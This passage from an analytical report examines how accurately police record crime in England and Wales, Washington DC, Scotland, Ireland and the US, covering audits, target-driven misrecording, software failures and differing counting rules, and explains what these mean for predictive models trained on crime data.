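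Each result also covers only three months, and a force may wait three to five years for the next one. The Metropolitan Police records about a sixth of all crime in England and Wales. Its score dates from 2022, before the new rule on conduct crimes and before the force replaced a records system it had used since the 1990s.

The 2023 rule change raised the measured rate for violent crime without any change in what officers did. If a victim reports stalking and an assault together and the force records only the stalking, that counted as one crime recorded out of two under the old rule and counts as one out of one under the new rule. HMICFRS says it cannot directly compare violent crime before and after the change, although it also publishes the improvement from 2014 to 2025 as a single figure. It believes most of the recent rise is real. Most of the longer-term rise came before the rule change.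 By the 2021–22 round, the overall rate had already risen by 12.4 of its 14.3 percentage points, and the rate for violence by 23.1 of its 26.7.

The Office for Statistics Regulation puts recording accuracy in 2021–22 at 92.4% (±0.3 points), citing a 2023 HMICFRS report, but HMICFRS now gives 92.9%. Neither body explains the difference, which is larger than the stated margin, so HMICFRS may have recalculated the figure. At the current volume of crime, half a point is about 30,000 records a year.

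The 2025–27 inspections may not produce a new national rate. HMICFRS has stopped grading forces on crime recording and will check small samples in each one, concentrating on domestic abuse and antisocial behaviour. It will carry out a full audit only where it has concerns. This directs effort to the weakest areas, but a decline elsewhere, for instance in the recording of burglary, may go unnoticed. The rates for Sussex and for Devon and Cornwall both fell by about nine points between full audits, and HMICFRS says a few forces improved only when it audited them again.

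### The lost accreditation

Accreditation means that statistics meet the Office for Statistics Regulation's code of practice on trustworthiness, quality and value. Police-recorded crime lost this status in January 2014, when the UK Statistics Authority, the regulator's parent body, cited "accumulating evidence" that the underlying police data might be unreliable. Part of that evidence came from ONS, which had compared police records with the crimes that survey respondents said the police knew about. The number of police records fell from 87% of the survey figure in 2006/07 to 70% in 2011/12. Nobody was regularly auditing the forces at the time, so the Authority could not rule out a decline in recording standards. Ten months later, HMICFRS found that forces had failed to record about one in five reported crimes.

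The statistics on unlawful deaths regained accreditation in December 2016. They come from the Homicide Index, a Home Office database with a detailed entry for each killing. Officials update the entries as the police investigate and the courts reach verdicts. All other police-recorded crime statistics remain unaccredited.

In its 2024 review, the Office for Statistics Regulation found that forces had greatly improved their crime recording but that the Home Office did not know enough about how they checked it. The Home Office can spot a missing month or an implausible total in the data it receives, but not a crime that a force left out, and it did not monitor forces' own checks for such omissions. The regulator called this a significant risk and made ten recommendations that it considers critical to address before it reassesses the statistics. It wants the Home Office to learn how each force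 checks its data and how the different records systems affect quality, ONS to tell users more about the weaknesses of the figures, and all the bodies involved to share what they know.

The review also reported that ONS preferred police figures to the survey for 20 types of offence. ONS rated the police figures good for only three of these (homicide and two kinds of robbery), moderate for 11 and poor for six.

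ONS and the Home Office published an action plan in February 2025. The Home Office had already surveyed forces about their records systems and planned to follow up in depth with some of them. It committed to updating its manual for internal audits by that summer. It left the harder work of collecting yearly evidence of how each force checks its data, and making those checks consistent, to "the longer term". It also set up a group to find out how records systems could hold the offences that come under a principal crime, the gap the Domestic Abuse Commissioner objected to.

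ONS published the most recent account of progress, *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales*, in July 2026. It has added material on records systems, audit results and its quality ratings to its user guide, and describes the rest of the plan as continuing. It does not report that the Home Office has finished reviewing the forces' own checks. Until that review is finished, the regulator has little reason to reconsider accreditation. Forces can use their records in software whether or not the national statistics are accredited.

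### Why the police and the survey disagree

ONS still tracks the ratio of crimes recorded by the police to crimes that survey respondents say the police came to know about, for the offences that both sources cover. The ratio was between 0.6 and 0.8 in nearly every year from 2003 to 2015. It passed 1 in the year to March 2017, peaked at 1.81 in the year to March 2023 and was 1.66 in the year to March 2026.

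The pandemic probably exaggerated the peak. Survey respondents that year described crimes from as far back as April 2021, when social restrictions still affected crime, while the police figures began in April 2022.

The ratio is now far above 1, and both its level and its rise need explaining. In *Exploring diverging trends between the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (2024), which deals mainly with violence, ONS tested three adjustments for the year to March 2024. The table gives the effect of each on its own.

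| Adjustment | Ratio for violence |
|---|---|
| None | 2.64 |
| Add violence against children aged 10 to 15 to the survey figure | 2.01 |
| Remove domestic violence from both sources | 1.89 |
| Remove the survey's cap on repeat incidents | 1.44 |

In the year to March 2023, the survey's face-to-face questions gave an estimate of 72,000 victims of domestic violence. The questions people answered privately on a tablet gave an estimate of 491,000 victims of domestic abuse involving force.

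ONS concludes that the three adjustments together fully explain the excess. That is plausible, but removing the cap, the adjustment with the largest effect, is also the least certain. It raises the survey's estimate of violent incidents from 1.1 million to 2.0 million, with a margin of error from 1.1 million to 3.0 million. Removing the cap could therefore have anywhere from no effect to one large enough to bring the ratio down to about 1 by itself.

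ONS attributes the rise in the ratio mainly to better recording by the police. The timing and the type of crime both fit this explanation. The ratio began to climb soon after the 2014 inspection, which found that violence was the worst-recorded group, and without violence the two sources follow similar trends. But the audits found a smaller improvement than this explanation requires. With all three adjustments, the ratio for violence doubled from 0.51 in the year to March 2016 to 1.01 in the year to March 2020. The recording rate for violence rose from 66.9% in 2014 to 90.0% in 2021–22, which would produce only about 35% more records from the same reports.

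Something else must have contributed to the rise. Since 2015 forces have had to record crimes reported by professionals without the victim's confirmation, and this change may have taken several years to have its full effect. Forces may also have begun to find crimes in the kinds of incident that auditors do not sample. Some of the rise may be noise in the survey. Over-recording, which the Office for Statistics Regulation raised as a possibility, explains very little, since removing 2.3% of police records would lower the latest ratio only from 1.66 to 1.62. In *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime*, Francis and Walby examine seven possible reasons for the disparity and build an "aligned" dataset to compare the two sources from 2010 onwards.

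Domestic burglary shows the opposite pattern, with a ratio of 0.79 in the year to March 2024 and a margin of error from 0.66 to 0.98. Police therefore recorded about a fifth fewer burglaries than survey respondents said the police knew about. Differences in coverage cannot explain the gap, because the police figures cover more people than the survey does. Some respondents may have wrongly said that the police knew. The police may also have recorded some break-ins as other offences, such as criminal damage, or not recorded them at all. The ratio cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the national audits since 2014 have not published a separate rate for burglary.

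## Why records go wrong: targets, judgement and software

Audits count missing and wrong records but rarely establish the cause. A burglary can end up in the criminal damage figures because a commander wanted fewer recorded burglaries, because an officer misunderstood the rules or because a computer filled in the wrong field. The entry looks the same in each case. The cause matters to anyone who uses the data because pressure from targets distorts the offences that managers watch most closely, while a software fault affects every record made until somebody fixes it.

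### How a target rewards a bad record

Suppose a police district records 100 burglaries in a month and solves 20 of them. Its managers want fewer burglaries and a higher share solved. If officers reclassify 20 of the unsolved burglaries as criminal damage, the count drops to 80 and the share solved rises from 20% to 25%, although nobody has prevented a burglary or caught another burglar. Both figures would improve just as much if officers never recorded those 20 burglaries or later cancelled the records.

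In November 2013 four serving and retired officers described such methods to MPs. Rodger Patrick, a former chief inspector in West Midlands Police, said officers called the practice "cuffing", after the magician who makes things vanish up a sleeve. According to the Public Administration Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013), he said officers did this by disbelieving the victim, logging a theft as lost property, or recording break-ins to five or six cars with different owners as one crime. He said they also recorded burglaries as thefts.

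Patrick also described "nodding", a trick for raising the number of solved crimes. Officers drove a prisoner around, and in return for favours he nodded at houses he had supposedly burgled. This does not change the count of burglaries but may attribute some to the wrong person, which matters for any software that scores people on their offending history.

James Patrick, a Metropolitan Police constable who had analysed crime data for the force, said that officers in one borough recorded clear robberies as "theft-snatch", a category the Home Office did not recognise. Some internal reports showed street robbery up by 400%. A few days later, the same reports showed no rise in robbery but a sharp rise in theft-snatch. He also said that colleagues had found that as many as 300 burglaries disappeared from the system within a couple of weeks, after managers intervened.

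His most serious evidence concerned sexual offences. He judged that about 80% of the cancellations he examined were wrong, as were 70% of the decisions to log a report as a crime-related incident. From this he estimated that the force was under-recording rape and serious sexual offences by 22% to 25%. He also said that some officers kept a case as an incident until they had solved it, then recorded the crime and its solution together. If a model were trained on such records to estimate which cases are solvable, its training data would include too few unsolved cases.

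These figures came from one officer's reading of the files, but the national inspection a year later provides a rough check on them. It found that forces had failed to record about 26% of the sexual offences reported to them, close to his estimate. For rape alone, HMICFRS put the shortfall at 11.7%.

In April 2014, MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee reported strong evidence that police under-recorded crime and that numerical targets gave officers a reason to do it, according to UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). The committee still thought crime was falling overall, but said poor recording might have exaggerated the fall for some offences and areas. It also called the end of regular external audits in 2007 a mistake, as Full Fact's *Police crime figures* notes. By then, James Patrick had said that the Metropolitan Police forced him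 to resign, and the committee had "grave doubts" that the force had treated him fairly.

In July, the Home Office's *Government Response to the Thirteenth Report from the Public Administration Select Committee* (2014) said that the government had already removed central targets and was publishing more about how police closed cases. The government refused to take responsibility for the accuracy of the data, because that would mean individually checking 900,000 records a quarter, and left that responsibility with chief constables.

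Targets set by ministers therefore cannot account for everything the 2014 inspection found. Forces and their elected commissioners could still set their own targets, and a review published by the UK government (2015) described forces as dropping them gradually. The unit that checked the Metropolitan Police's crime records told James Patrick that part of the problem of missing crimes was simply ignorance of the Counting Rules.

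### Washington and the New York model

New York's police department built its management around crime figures in the early 1990s. Under its CompStat system, the department combined up-to-date crime data with rapid deployment and held local commanders responsible for the results. Commanders had to explain any rise in the crime figures, which their own officers produced. Washington's Metropolitan Police Department adopted parts of the system from 2002.

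Research has consistently found that this arrangement gives police a reason to influence the numbers, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). In New York, whistleblowers alleged that officers had manipulated the figures. The department commissioned an independent review by David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, who in April 2013 recommended stronger internal oversight. An incentive alone does not establish how many records anyone changed, and the inquiries in Washington also had difficulty determining this.

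Investigations into Washington, D.C.'s crime figures began in the summer of 2025, while President Trump was placing the city's police under federal control and local officials were replying that crime was already falling. The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee interviewed eight current or suspended district commanders. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), the majority's staff report, concluded that the police chief, Pamela Smith, had pressed commanders to keep serious offences out of the daily public report.

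That report covers only nine categories of felony, so reclassifying an offence can remove it from public view. One commander said he had reported a shooting in which nobody was hit to his superiors as assault with a dangerous weapon, which is one of the nine. A senior officer replied that it was endangerment with a firearm, which the report does not cover. Another commander found reports of burglary coded as unlawful entry and theft, including one from a victim who had come home to an open door and a missing television.

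The burglary is the clearer example of a wrong code. Endangerment with a firearm covers reckless shots that hit nobody, so that code may sometimes be correct. The commander objected to how the department told officers to use it. He also said the chief required senior officers to discuss such cases before anyone classified them. By his account, this was new and put people who were accountable for the crime totals in charge of individual records.

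Commanders also described being blamed when the numbers rose. One said that after about 13 robberies in his district in a single night or day, the chief called him to the front of the next briefing and asked how he could let them happen. Several witnesses said that colleagues lost their posts after bad news or disagreement.

The committee did not count how many reports the police had changed. A separate investigation by the US Attorney's office found a significant number of misclassified reports that made crime appear lower, according to the Rapid City Post's *Congressional panel accuses DC police chief of pressuring commanders*. Smith, who had by then announced her resignation, said she did not believe anyone manipulated the figures during her tenure. The police department's internal affairs investigators later upheld claims against some of its leaders, according to a House Oversight Committee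 letter (2026).

House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* drew a different conclusion from the same interviews, reporting that every commander had testified that crime was falling. That testimony is compatible with the majority's findings. Homicides, which are hard to hide, have fallen every year since 2023, as NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* points out. Most likely, violence did fall and the published figures for some offences exaggerated the fall, but none of the inquiries supports an estimate of the exaggeration.

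In July 2026 the city's inspector general reported a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the department's controls over crime data between 2015 and 2025. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, noted that the report indicated no fraud or intent. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the inspectors did not set out to test whether individual records were accurate. They examined the checks that should have caught errors and found that the main one no longer existed. Until about 2013, a unit outside the patrol chain of command had compared each offence code with the written account and returned faulty reports to the officer. The department disbanded the unit and never replaced it.

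The police accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations. They are setting up an Office of Data Integrity and Analytics with a branch to review reports, and introduced compulsory training in classification in February 2026. But they declined to have the new reviewers examine how dispatchers first classify emergency calls, which leaves a serious gap. In August 2025, a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log calls about three separate burglaries under one number, believing that they concerned a single event. The dispatcher queried the instruction and the police recorded all three. If they had recorded only one, a reviewer who saw only finished crime reports would have had no sign that the other two were missing. English auditors start from the calls for this reason.

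The code is the least reliable part of a downgraded record. The written account of the missing television still describes a burglary. A newspaper found misclassified assaults in Los Angeles by using a text classifier to look for this kind of mismatch. A forecasting system that uses only codes, places and dates will miss the burglary.

### Recording just in case

English and Welsh forces have also faced pressure to record too many crimes. Until the inspections that began in 2025, HMICFRS graded forces on the crimes they failed to record but not on those they recorded unnecessarily, so recording a crime was the safe choice when a report was doubtful. Forces told the Office for Statistics Regulation that the attitude was "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us".

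One force said that it started "recording everything" after a poor grade. Its measured accuracy rose substantially, but it also recorded crimes that it later disproved and had to cancel. A forecast that used its newest records would have included some of these events before they were cancelled. Forces and other bodies told the regulator that over-recording is most common in stalking, harassment, domestic abuse and malicious communications. According to HMICFRS, it often happens in forces that are trying to improve, and some defend it as good service to victims.

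Caution also keeps doubtful records in the system. Police staff often decide against asking to cancel a rape record because they find the process too onerous, and registrars may refuse requests because the standard of proof is high. Several forces told the regulator about recorded rapes that they believed had not occurred. However, a force's disbelief does not make a record wrong under the rules. The high standard exists because of cases like those James Patrick described, in which officers built an investigation around reasons to cancel an allegation. In 2023 the Home Office changed the evidence needed to cancel a rape record, which the regulator expects to reduce over-recording.

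By the audit figures, only 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been recorded, so the effect of this caution is modest. It also does not cancel out the older under-recording, because the officers who gave evidence in 2013 spoke mostly of robbery, burglary and sexual offences, whereas over-recording is concentrated in stalking, harassment and messages. A model trained on a long run of data could therefore overestimate how fast harassment has grown.

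### Does the 2026 framework bring the old incentive back?

The UK government's *Police Performance Framework* brings back national targets and compares forces across six areas of their work. It comes with a new system for sorting forces into performance tiers, "turnaround teams" for weak forces, and powers for the Home Secretary to intervene in the worst cases. Only some of its headline measures use police records, so a missing record could help a force more on some measures than on others.

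| Headline measure | Counted from | Aim | Does leaving out a crime record improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife-enabled crime | Police records, nationally | Halve within a decade | Yes |
| Town-centre theft and robbery | Police records, by force | Decrease | Yes |
| People who experience domestic abuse, sexual assault or stalking | Crime Survey, nationally | Halve within a decade | No |
| Charges for violence against women and girls | Number of charges, by force | Increase | No |
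| Charge rate for child sexual abuse and exploitation | Police outcomes, by force | Increase | Yes, if nobody is charged |
| Cases of violence against women and girls closed because the victim does not support action | Number of cases, by force | Decrease | Yes, if the victim would have withdrawn |

The framework avoids the crudest version of the old mistake by setting no target for total recorded crime, and it says that a rise is welcome when victims have more confidence or police record better. The target for violence against women and girls uses a survey, which police officers cannot edit. Town-centre crime has two headline measures, the recorded total and the number of cases solved. Deleting an unsolved theft still lowers the recorded total, but it does not improve the second measure, as it would if that measure were the share of cases solved.

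The knife-crime target is more vulnerable to misrecording. Whether a robbery counts as knife-enabled can depend on a flag, and an officer who leaves the flag off lowers the figure without changing the offence code. The Home Office will also monitor hospital admissions for knife injuries, which should reveal a false fall in recorded stabbings but not in robberies where the attacker only showed the knife. The target is national, which weakens the pressure on any one force, but ministers will still want the forces with the most knife crime to reduce it.

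The framework's measures for shoplifting conflict. One is based on the expectation that recorded shop theft will rise, because shops under-report it, while another includes shop theft in the town-centre crime that forces should reduce. A chief constable whose officers persuade more shopkeepers to report thefts would improve the data but miss the aim of reducing recorded town-centre crime.

So the framework revives the incentive, though for fewer offences and with more cross-checks. The timing is awkward because HMICFRS has just stopped grading forces on crime recording. The Home Office plans to compare police figures with the Crime Survey, but the survey's sample is too small to check a single force's town centres. The Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* argues that a few targets can improve performance if police use them in a sophisticated way. If so, accurate recording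 should be one of those targets.

The main protection inside a force is to separate the people who decide what counts as a crime from those who are accountable for the crime totals. The Office for Statistics Regulation reports that one force called this a "sterile corridor". Under Home Office guidance, the force crime registrar should be independent of performance staff and report directly to the chief officer responsible for crime data. MPs had wanted registrars to hold a rank equivalent to deputy chief constable, but the government refused, partly because not all registrars are police officers. Registrars' influence therefore depends on the chief officers above them, and HMICFRS found that some poorly performing forces involved registrars too little in the boards that run the force.

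### Rules that officers read differently

Honest officers also reach different decisions about whether to record a crime. James Patrick told MPs that some officers in the Metropolitan Police applied charging standards when making this decision. They considered whether the evidence was strong enough for court, but the rules require officers to record a crime if it probably happened. An officer who makes this mistake will leave out crimes with weak evidence, such as an assault without witnesses, and record those with CCTV.

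The Office for Statistics Regulation spoke to nine forces, most of which blamed differences in interpretation mainly on the complexity of the Counting Rules. Simpler rules might not solve the problem, because the regulator also found that forces can check their data less when rules are too simple. Several forces said that some officers did not understand when to apply the domestic abuse flag. Forces also use the online crime flag inconsistently. Counts of flagged crimes may therefore differ between two stations because their officers were trained differently.

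Some offences, such as the basic and more serious forms of stalking, are hard to tell apart even for someone who knows the rules. Forces expect a detective to investigate the more serious form, so the classification determines who takes the case. The officer's first reading of the victim's account can therefore affect what evidence the police collect, and a file with little evidence may then seem to confirm that the case was minor.

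HMICFRS describes a 2022 case in which a man who had recently left his partner began to receive messages threatening him and his new partner. The force recorded malicious communications instead of stalking. Each message alone fits that description, but someone has to consider the relationship and the repetition to recognise stalking.

Malicious communications pose a further difficulty because the law does not define "grossly offensive". Force crime registrars meet in regional groups, and one group agreed a common approach to the phrase for all its forces. Registrars can also ask the National Crime Registrar at the Home Office questions, and the answers go on a shared online platform. Regional agreement makes records from forces within a region more comparable, but forces in different regions could still interpret the phrase differently, and an analyst might mistake this for a difference in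 crime levels.

### Central units and front-line recording

Another remedy is to have fewer people decide how crimes are recorded. In a centralised force, a dedicated crime management unit checks and finalises the records. Tens or hundreds of specialists can apply the rules more consistently than thousands of patrol officers who have other work to do. Many of the forces the regulator consulted regard this as best practice. Several had dropped it to save money and had since brought it back or wanted to.

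The before-and-after evidence is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the unit.

| Force | Earlier recording rate | Later recording rate | Changes to recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 83.4% (2018) | 96.4% (2021–22) | New teams, procedures, training and oversight; central unit brought back |
| Gloucestershire | 86.0% (2021) | 97.6% (2023) | Much larger central unit, recording close to the first call, training, auditors |
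| Greater Manchester | 77.7% (2020) | 90.6% (2021–22) | Oversight boards, extra checks and training; no central unit until August 2023 |
| Metropolitan Police | 89.5% (2016–20) | 91.7% (2021–22) | Central unit throughout |

Gloucestershire turned its unit into a Crime Standards Bureau, which records crimes as close as possible to the victim's first call. New staff had extensive training and regular refreshers, and two auditors from a separate department checked the work. The 2023 rule change helped the force's second result, but it can explain little of the 11.6-point gain, because the national rate rose by only 1.9 points between the two audit rounds and part of that rise was real improvement.

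Both of Cleveland's audits came before the 2023 change, so its 13-point gain is easier to interpret. The force changed almost everything at once. A consultancy wrote new procedures, senior officers discussed recording at every meeting of a governance group, and a dashboard tracked the registrar's own audits. The force said improvement began once it had a process and a management structure.

Results from the other two forces suggest that a central unit is not the whole answer. Greater Manchester gained nearly 13 points before it had one. The Metropolitan Police has had one for years, and its small rise between audits was within the margin of error. James Patrick's evidence suggests one reason is that in 2013 the Metropolitan unit, though doing its best, had too few staff to stop officers asking for unjustified cancellations. A unit that cannot check most records leaves most recording decisions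 unchanged. All three large improvements involved new training together with audits or extra checks of the records.

Reforming how crime is recorded also changes a model's training data. Gloucestershire's improvement alone would produce about 13% more records from the same reports, with the largest rise in the offences its officers used to miss. A forecasting system would register growth in those offences, even though the increase came from better recording.

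### What record systems add

Each force buys its own crime-recording software. At the time of the regulator's 2024 review, forces used seven systems: 26 forces used Niche, nine used Athena and four used Connect. Knowing which system a force uses only partly indicates how its data will look, because forces adapt the software to their own needs. At one point they were running more than ten versions of Niche. Of two forces with the same system, one regularly checked flags and the other did not.

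Forces told the regulator that Athena tends to complete certain fields automatically with incorrect information. This is worse for prediction than ordinary carelessness because an automatic entry repeats the same mistake, while mistyped addresses mostly scatter. For example, if a system filled empty location fields with the address of the police station, hotspot software would count every crime without a known location as having happened there and could wrongly mark the station as the town's worst hotspot. The nine Athena forces manage their supplier as a group and so receive the same upgrades, which means that a repair or a new fault should reach all nine together.

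James Patrick told the MPs that two Metropolitan Police systems gave burglary figures for the same London borough that differed by several per cent. He could find no explanation, and analysts in the force had known about the discrepancy for some time.

Software settings also determine who can change a record and whether the change is logged. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General found that Washington's system lacked basic access controls, and officers said that others could change the classification of their reports without their knowledge. The department is now checking user accounts on the system, Mark43, and restricting what each can do until the supplier provides a permanent fix. Without a record of who changed a code and why, neither an auditor nor an analyst can tell a correction from a downgrade. A software change also played a part in the loss of the department's review unit, which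 the department disbanded while moving to an earlier system called Cobalt.

### When a new system stops the data

The most visible failures come when a force replaces its software. Greater Manchester Police could not send the Home Office crime data for the nine months from July 2019 to March 2020. Devon and Cornwall Police had a fifteen-month gap, from October 2022 to December 2023. Both forces kept dealing with crimes, but the data did not reach the national statistics. Greater Manchester needed costly, labour-intensive workarounds to fix the problem.

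A careless analyst can turn a gap in reporting into an apparent fall in crime. If an area has a steady 1,000 crimes a month but its force reports only April, May and June, software that reads the nine blank months as zeros will calculate a monthly average of 3,000 ÷ 12, or 250. Crime then appears to have fallen by three quarters, and a model that compares forces would direct resources elsewhere. When full reporting resumed, the same model would show that crime had quadrupled.

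Leaving out the blank months gives the right average in this example only because crime there never varies. Greater Manchester's gap ran from summer to the end of winter, so a model trained on that year would have had no local evidence about autumn or Christmas. Filling the gap with another city's pattern would assume that local crime follows the same calendar, which may be reasonable for a regional total but is much less so for a particular street.

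Data from before and after a gap may not be comparable. Greater Manchester's submissions resumed with April 2020, the first full month of the national Covid lockdown, so any difference from June 2019 mixes the effects of the new software and of people staying at home. Under-recording is a third possible cause, since an inspection in 2020 found that the force was recording only 77.7% of reported crime.

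Devon and Cornwall's case is worse because several changes came between September 2022 and January 2024. The force changed its record system, the Home Office changed the rule on conduct crimes, and new codes for intimate images took effect in January 2024. The force had also recorded only 84.0% of reported crime in its 2021–22 audit, and HMICFRS later found that it had improved. If stalking was higher after the gap than before it, nobody could tell from the national tables how much of the rise was due to each of these causes.

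A force's own forecasting software usually draws on its internal system, so it may keep working during a failure that leaves the national tables blank. The problem for this software is errors in transferring old records to a new system. One force that had recently moved to Niche reported problems mapping its data onto the new system. If an old code for attempted burglary has no exact match and is moved to a general category, a search for burglaries will miss those records while the total number of crimes stays the same. To find the error, the force has to compare the counts for each offence and area in both systems before it switches the old one off.

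## Recording rules in Scotland, Ireland and the United States

Outside England and Wales, police mostly follow different rules, so the same event can produce different data even when officers record it correctly. The exception is Northern Ireland, where police use the NCRS and the Counting Rules, according to the Scottish Government's *Recorded Crime Statistics in Scotland*. Scotland introduced the Scottish Crime Recording Standard in 2004. Officers in Scotland and Ireland apply much the same test, deciding on the balance of probability whether a crime took place. The larger differences are in how police count crimes.

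### One robbery under five sets of rules

A man confronts two women beside a parked car. He punches the car's owner, takes her handbag, and punches her friend when the friend tries to stop him. Then he finds the car keys in the bag and drives away. Neither woman is badly hurt.

| Rules | Robbery | Assault | Vehicle theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Scotland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
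| Ireland | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| US summary system | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| US incident-based system | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, linked in one incident |

In England and Wales, the robbery absorbs the other offences against the owner. The friend is a second victim, so her assault counts separately.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish crime recording standard* also treats the punch to the owner as part of the robbery and the assault on her friend as a separate crime. But Scottish police generally count property crimes in addition to crimes against the person, which makes the car theft a third crime. A registrar could reasonably decide that taking the car was part of the robbery, especially if the man had demanded the keys, which would reduce the total to two. If he had carried a knife, police would add a crime for possessing it in a public place.

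Ireland has a primary offence rule, which resembles the English principal crime rule, and counts one offence per victim. The Central Statistics Office (CSO), which publishes Ireland's crime figures, sets out these rules in *Crime Counting Rules*. When a car theft is not the primary offence, Irish police can still enter it under its own code and mark it "non-primary". Statisticians then leave it out of the total, but an analyst can find it. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner found that most English systems cannot easily hold this kind of record.

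The United States has two systems. In the older one, the Summary Reporting System, police report monthly totals under the hierarchy rule, which counts only the most serious offence in each incident. Robbery ranks above assault and vehicle theft, so the assault on the friend is not counted, even though she is a different victim. The newer National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) accepts up to ten offences per incident, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). It also records details of the time, weapons, injuries, victims and stolen property. In NIBRS, the assault on the friend has its own entry, and the car is listed as property stolen in the robbery.

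If the man also takes the friend's phone, police in England and Scotland record two robberies, but US agencies using NIBRS still record one, with two victims. In 2025, NIBRS agencies reported 149,332 robberies with 190,927 victims. A country that counted one robbery per victim could therefore record up to 28% more robberies from the same events.

The difference is even larger for repeated violence. In the earlier example, a woman reports in one call that her partner has hit her ten times, and English police record one crime. Under the Scottish Government's *Scottish Crime Recording Standard*, police record a separate common assault for each date or place the victim can identify, so the count depends partly on her memory. They would record ten crimes if she could date each attack, but one if she could date none of them and all happened at home.

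### The American switch to NIBRS

The FBI (Federal Bureau of Investigation) made NIBRS the national standard in 2021. Participation is voluntary, as News From The States' *Preliminary FBI data shows sharp drop in violent crime* notes, and many agencies had not yet converted their systems. Agencies serving roughly a third of the population, including the New York and Los Angeles police departments, sent no NIBRS data that year.

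The FBI publishes estimates for 2021 but warns that they are not nationally representative or comparable with other years. The estimated robbery rate falls from 71.2 per 100,000 people in 2020 to 56.3 in 2021, then rises to 67.2 in 2022. A model trained on this series would learn a 21% fall and a 19% rebound, though missing data may account for much of both. The murder rate barely changed over those years (6.6, 6.5 and 6.6), so the missing data did not affect all offences equally. It may have affected robbery more because robbery is concentrated in big cities.

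The FBI has estimated missing figures since 1936. When an agency reports for only part of a year, the FBI scales up the months it has, so 300 robberies in nine months become 400 for the year. For an agency that reports little or nothing, it uses the crime rate of similar places in the same state.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the Justice Department's statistical agency, uses only NIBRS data and gives more weight to the agencies that reported to make up for those that didn't. If the reporting agencies cover 60% of the population in a group of similar places, each crime they report counts as about 1.67. BJS also publishes margins of error. The FBI now produces its own NIBRS-only estimates alongside the traditional ones and regards neither set as more accurate.

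All these methods assume that agencies that did not report resemble those that did. The assumption is reasonable when a few small towns are missing but weak when New York is, because no other American city is much like it. The estimates also cannot be used for place-based prediction, because they do not show where individual crimes happened.

Coverage has since recovered, partly because the FBI went back to accepting summary data. In the 2025 figures, published in August 2026, 17,075 agencies covered 96.2% of the population, 89.5% through NIBRS and 6.7% through the summary system. Every city police agency serving at least a million people reported for all 12 months.

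The release shows violent crime falling by 9.3% from 2024, the largest fall in the rate since the estimates began. Missing data cannot explain this, because coverage rose by only 0.6 percentage points and agencies that reported in both years show similar declines.

The hierarchy rule also still applies to these headline figures. To combine the two systems, the FBI converts NIBRS data into the summary format, which discards the additional offences. Even if the man had stabbed the friend, the headline figures would include one robbery and no assault. Researchers who need the second offence have to use the NIBRS files.

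Changes in definition also cause breaks in American crime figures. In 2013 the FBI began collecting rape data under a wider definition that no longer required force. The recorded rate rose 36% in a single year, from 26.9 to 36.5 per 100,000.

### The missing American audit

The United States has no equivalent of the HMICFRS audits, but the FBI runs a quality assurance review. Its auditors visit each state's crime-reporting programme about every three years and compare a sample of local case files with the data the state submitted. They check whether agencies chose the right offence and entered details correctly. The FBI also asks agencies to verify their data before the annual release.

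In these checks, auditors start from written reports, so they can find a burglary that an officer coded as theft but are unlikely to find one that nobody wrote up. As a result, no one can calculate an American recording rate to compare with the 94.8% for England and Wales.

The United States has a counterpart to the Crime Survey, the National Crime Victimization Survey. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares it with NIBRS. Such comparisons can show a national gap between what victims describe and what police record, but not which departments are responsible.

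### Scotland's audits

Scotland's police inspectorate, HMICS (2026), announced a new crime audit in August 2026, but its latest published results are from 2020. Police had closed 91.4% of incidents correctly and had counted and classified 90.8% of crimes correctly. Police Scotland, the single national force, aims for 95%. In that audit, the inspectorate found large differences between local divisions, as it had in three earlier audits.

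Police Scotland's own, more recent audit, *Scottish Crime Recording Standard (SCRS) Crime Audit 2023-24* (2025), covers records from January to March 2024. The force's crime registrars judged that officers had correctly handled 90.1% of 2,246 incidents, 88.7% of the 1,375 crimes that resulted from them, and 95.6% of cancelled crimes.

Accuracy on incidents ranged from 78.0% in Forth Valley to 97.8% in Lanarkshire. Forth Valley's sample had only 150 incidents, so its figure could be off by about seven points either way, but the gap between the two is almost 20 points. Edinburgh had the lowest accuracy on crimes, at 78.5%. The force attributes some of the errors to a new national crime system in which officers enter records directly. Others came from misunderstandings, such as some officers' belief that a driver who left a petrol station without paying had committed no crime if he paid later.

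A misclassified crime counts as an error in Scotland but does not lower the English recording rate, so these figures do not show that Scottish police miss more crime than English police. Scotland's statistics remain accredited even though the audits show the force below its own target, so accreditation does not guarantee that a particular record is right.

### Ireland's figures "under reservation"

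Ireland's national police, An Garda Síochána, record crimes on a database called PULSE, which is the only source of recorded crime data for the Central Statistics Office (CSO). In 2014 the Garda Inspectorate reported that officers left some crimes off PULSE, misclassified others, and marked crimes as solved when no offender had faced a sanction. The CSO suspended its crime statistics, reviewed the data and resumed publication in 2015 with a warning.

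CSO staff estimated how many crimes were missing from PULSE by reading logs of calls and other reports, choosing those that described an offence, and searching PULSE for a match. In the 2017 sample they found no match for 31 of 470 apparent crimes, or 7%, according to CSO's *Review of the Quality of Recorded Crime Statistics* (2018). The missing share was 2% for robberies, and 11% for thefts and for reports that someone had taken or interfered with a vehicle. Some of the 31 may not have been crimes, because officers did not always note why they had decided that no crime had occurred.

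The CSO now reports a fall from 18% in 2011 to 12% in 2015 and 7% in 2017. The first part of that fall is doubtful because the CSO originally put the 2015 figure at 17%, and the later 12% covers fewer types of crime. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come after 2015.

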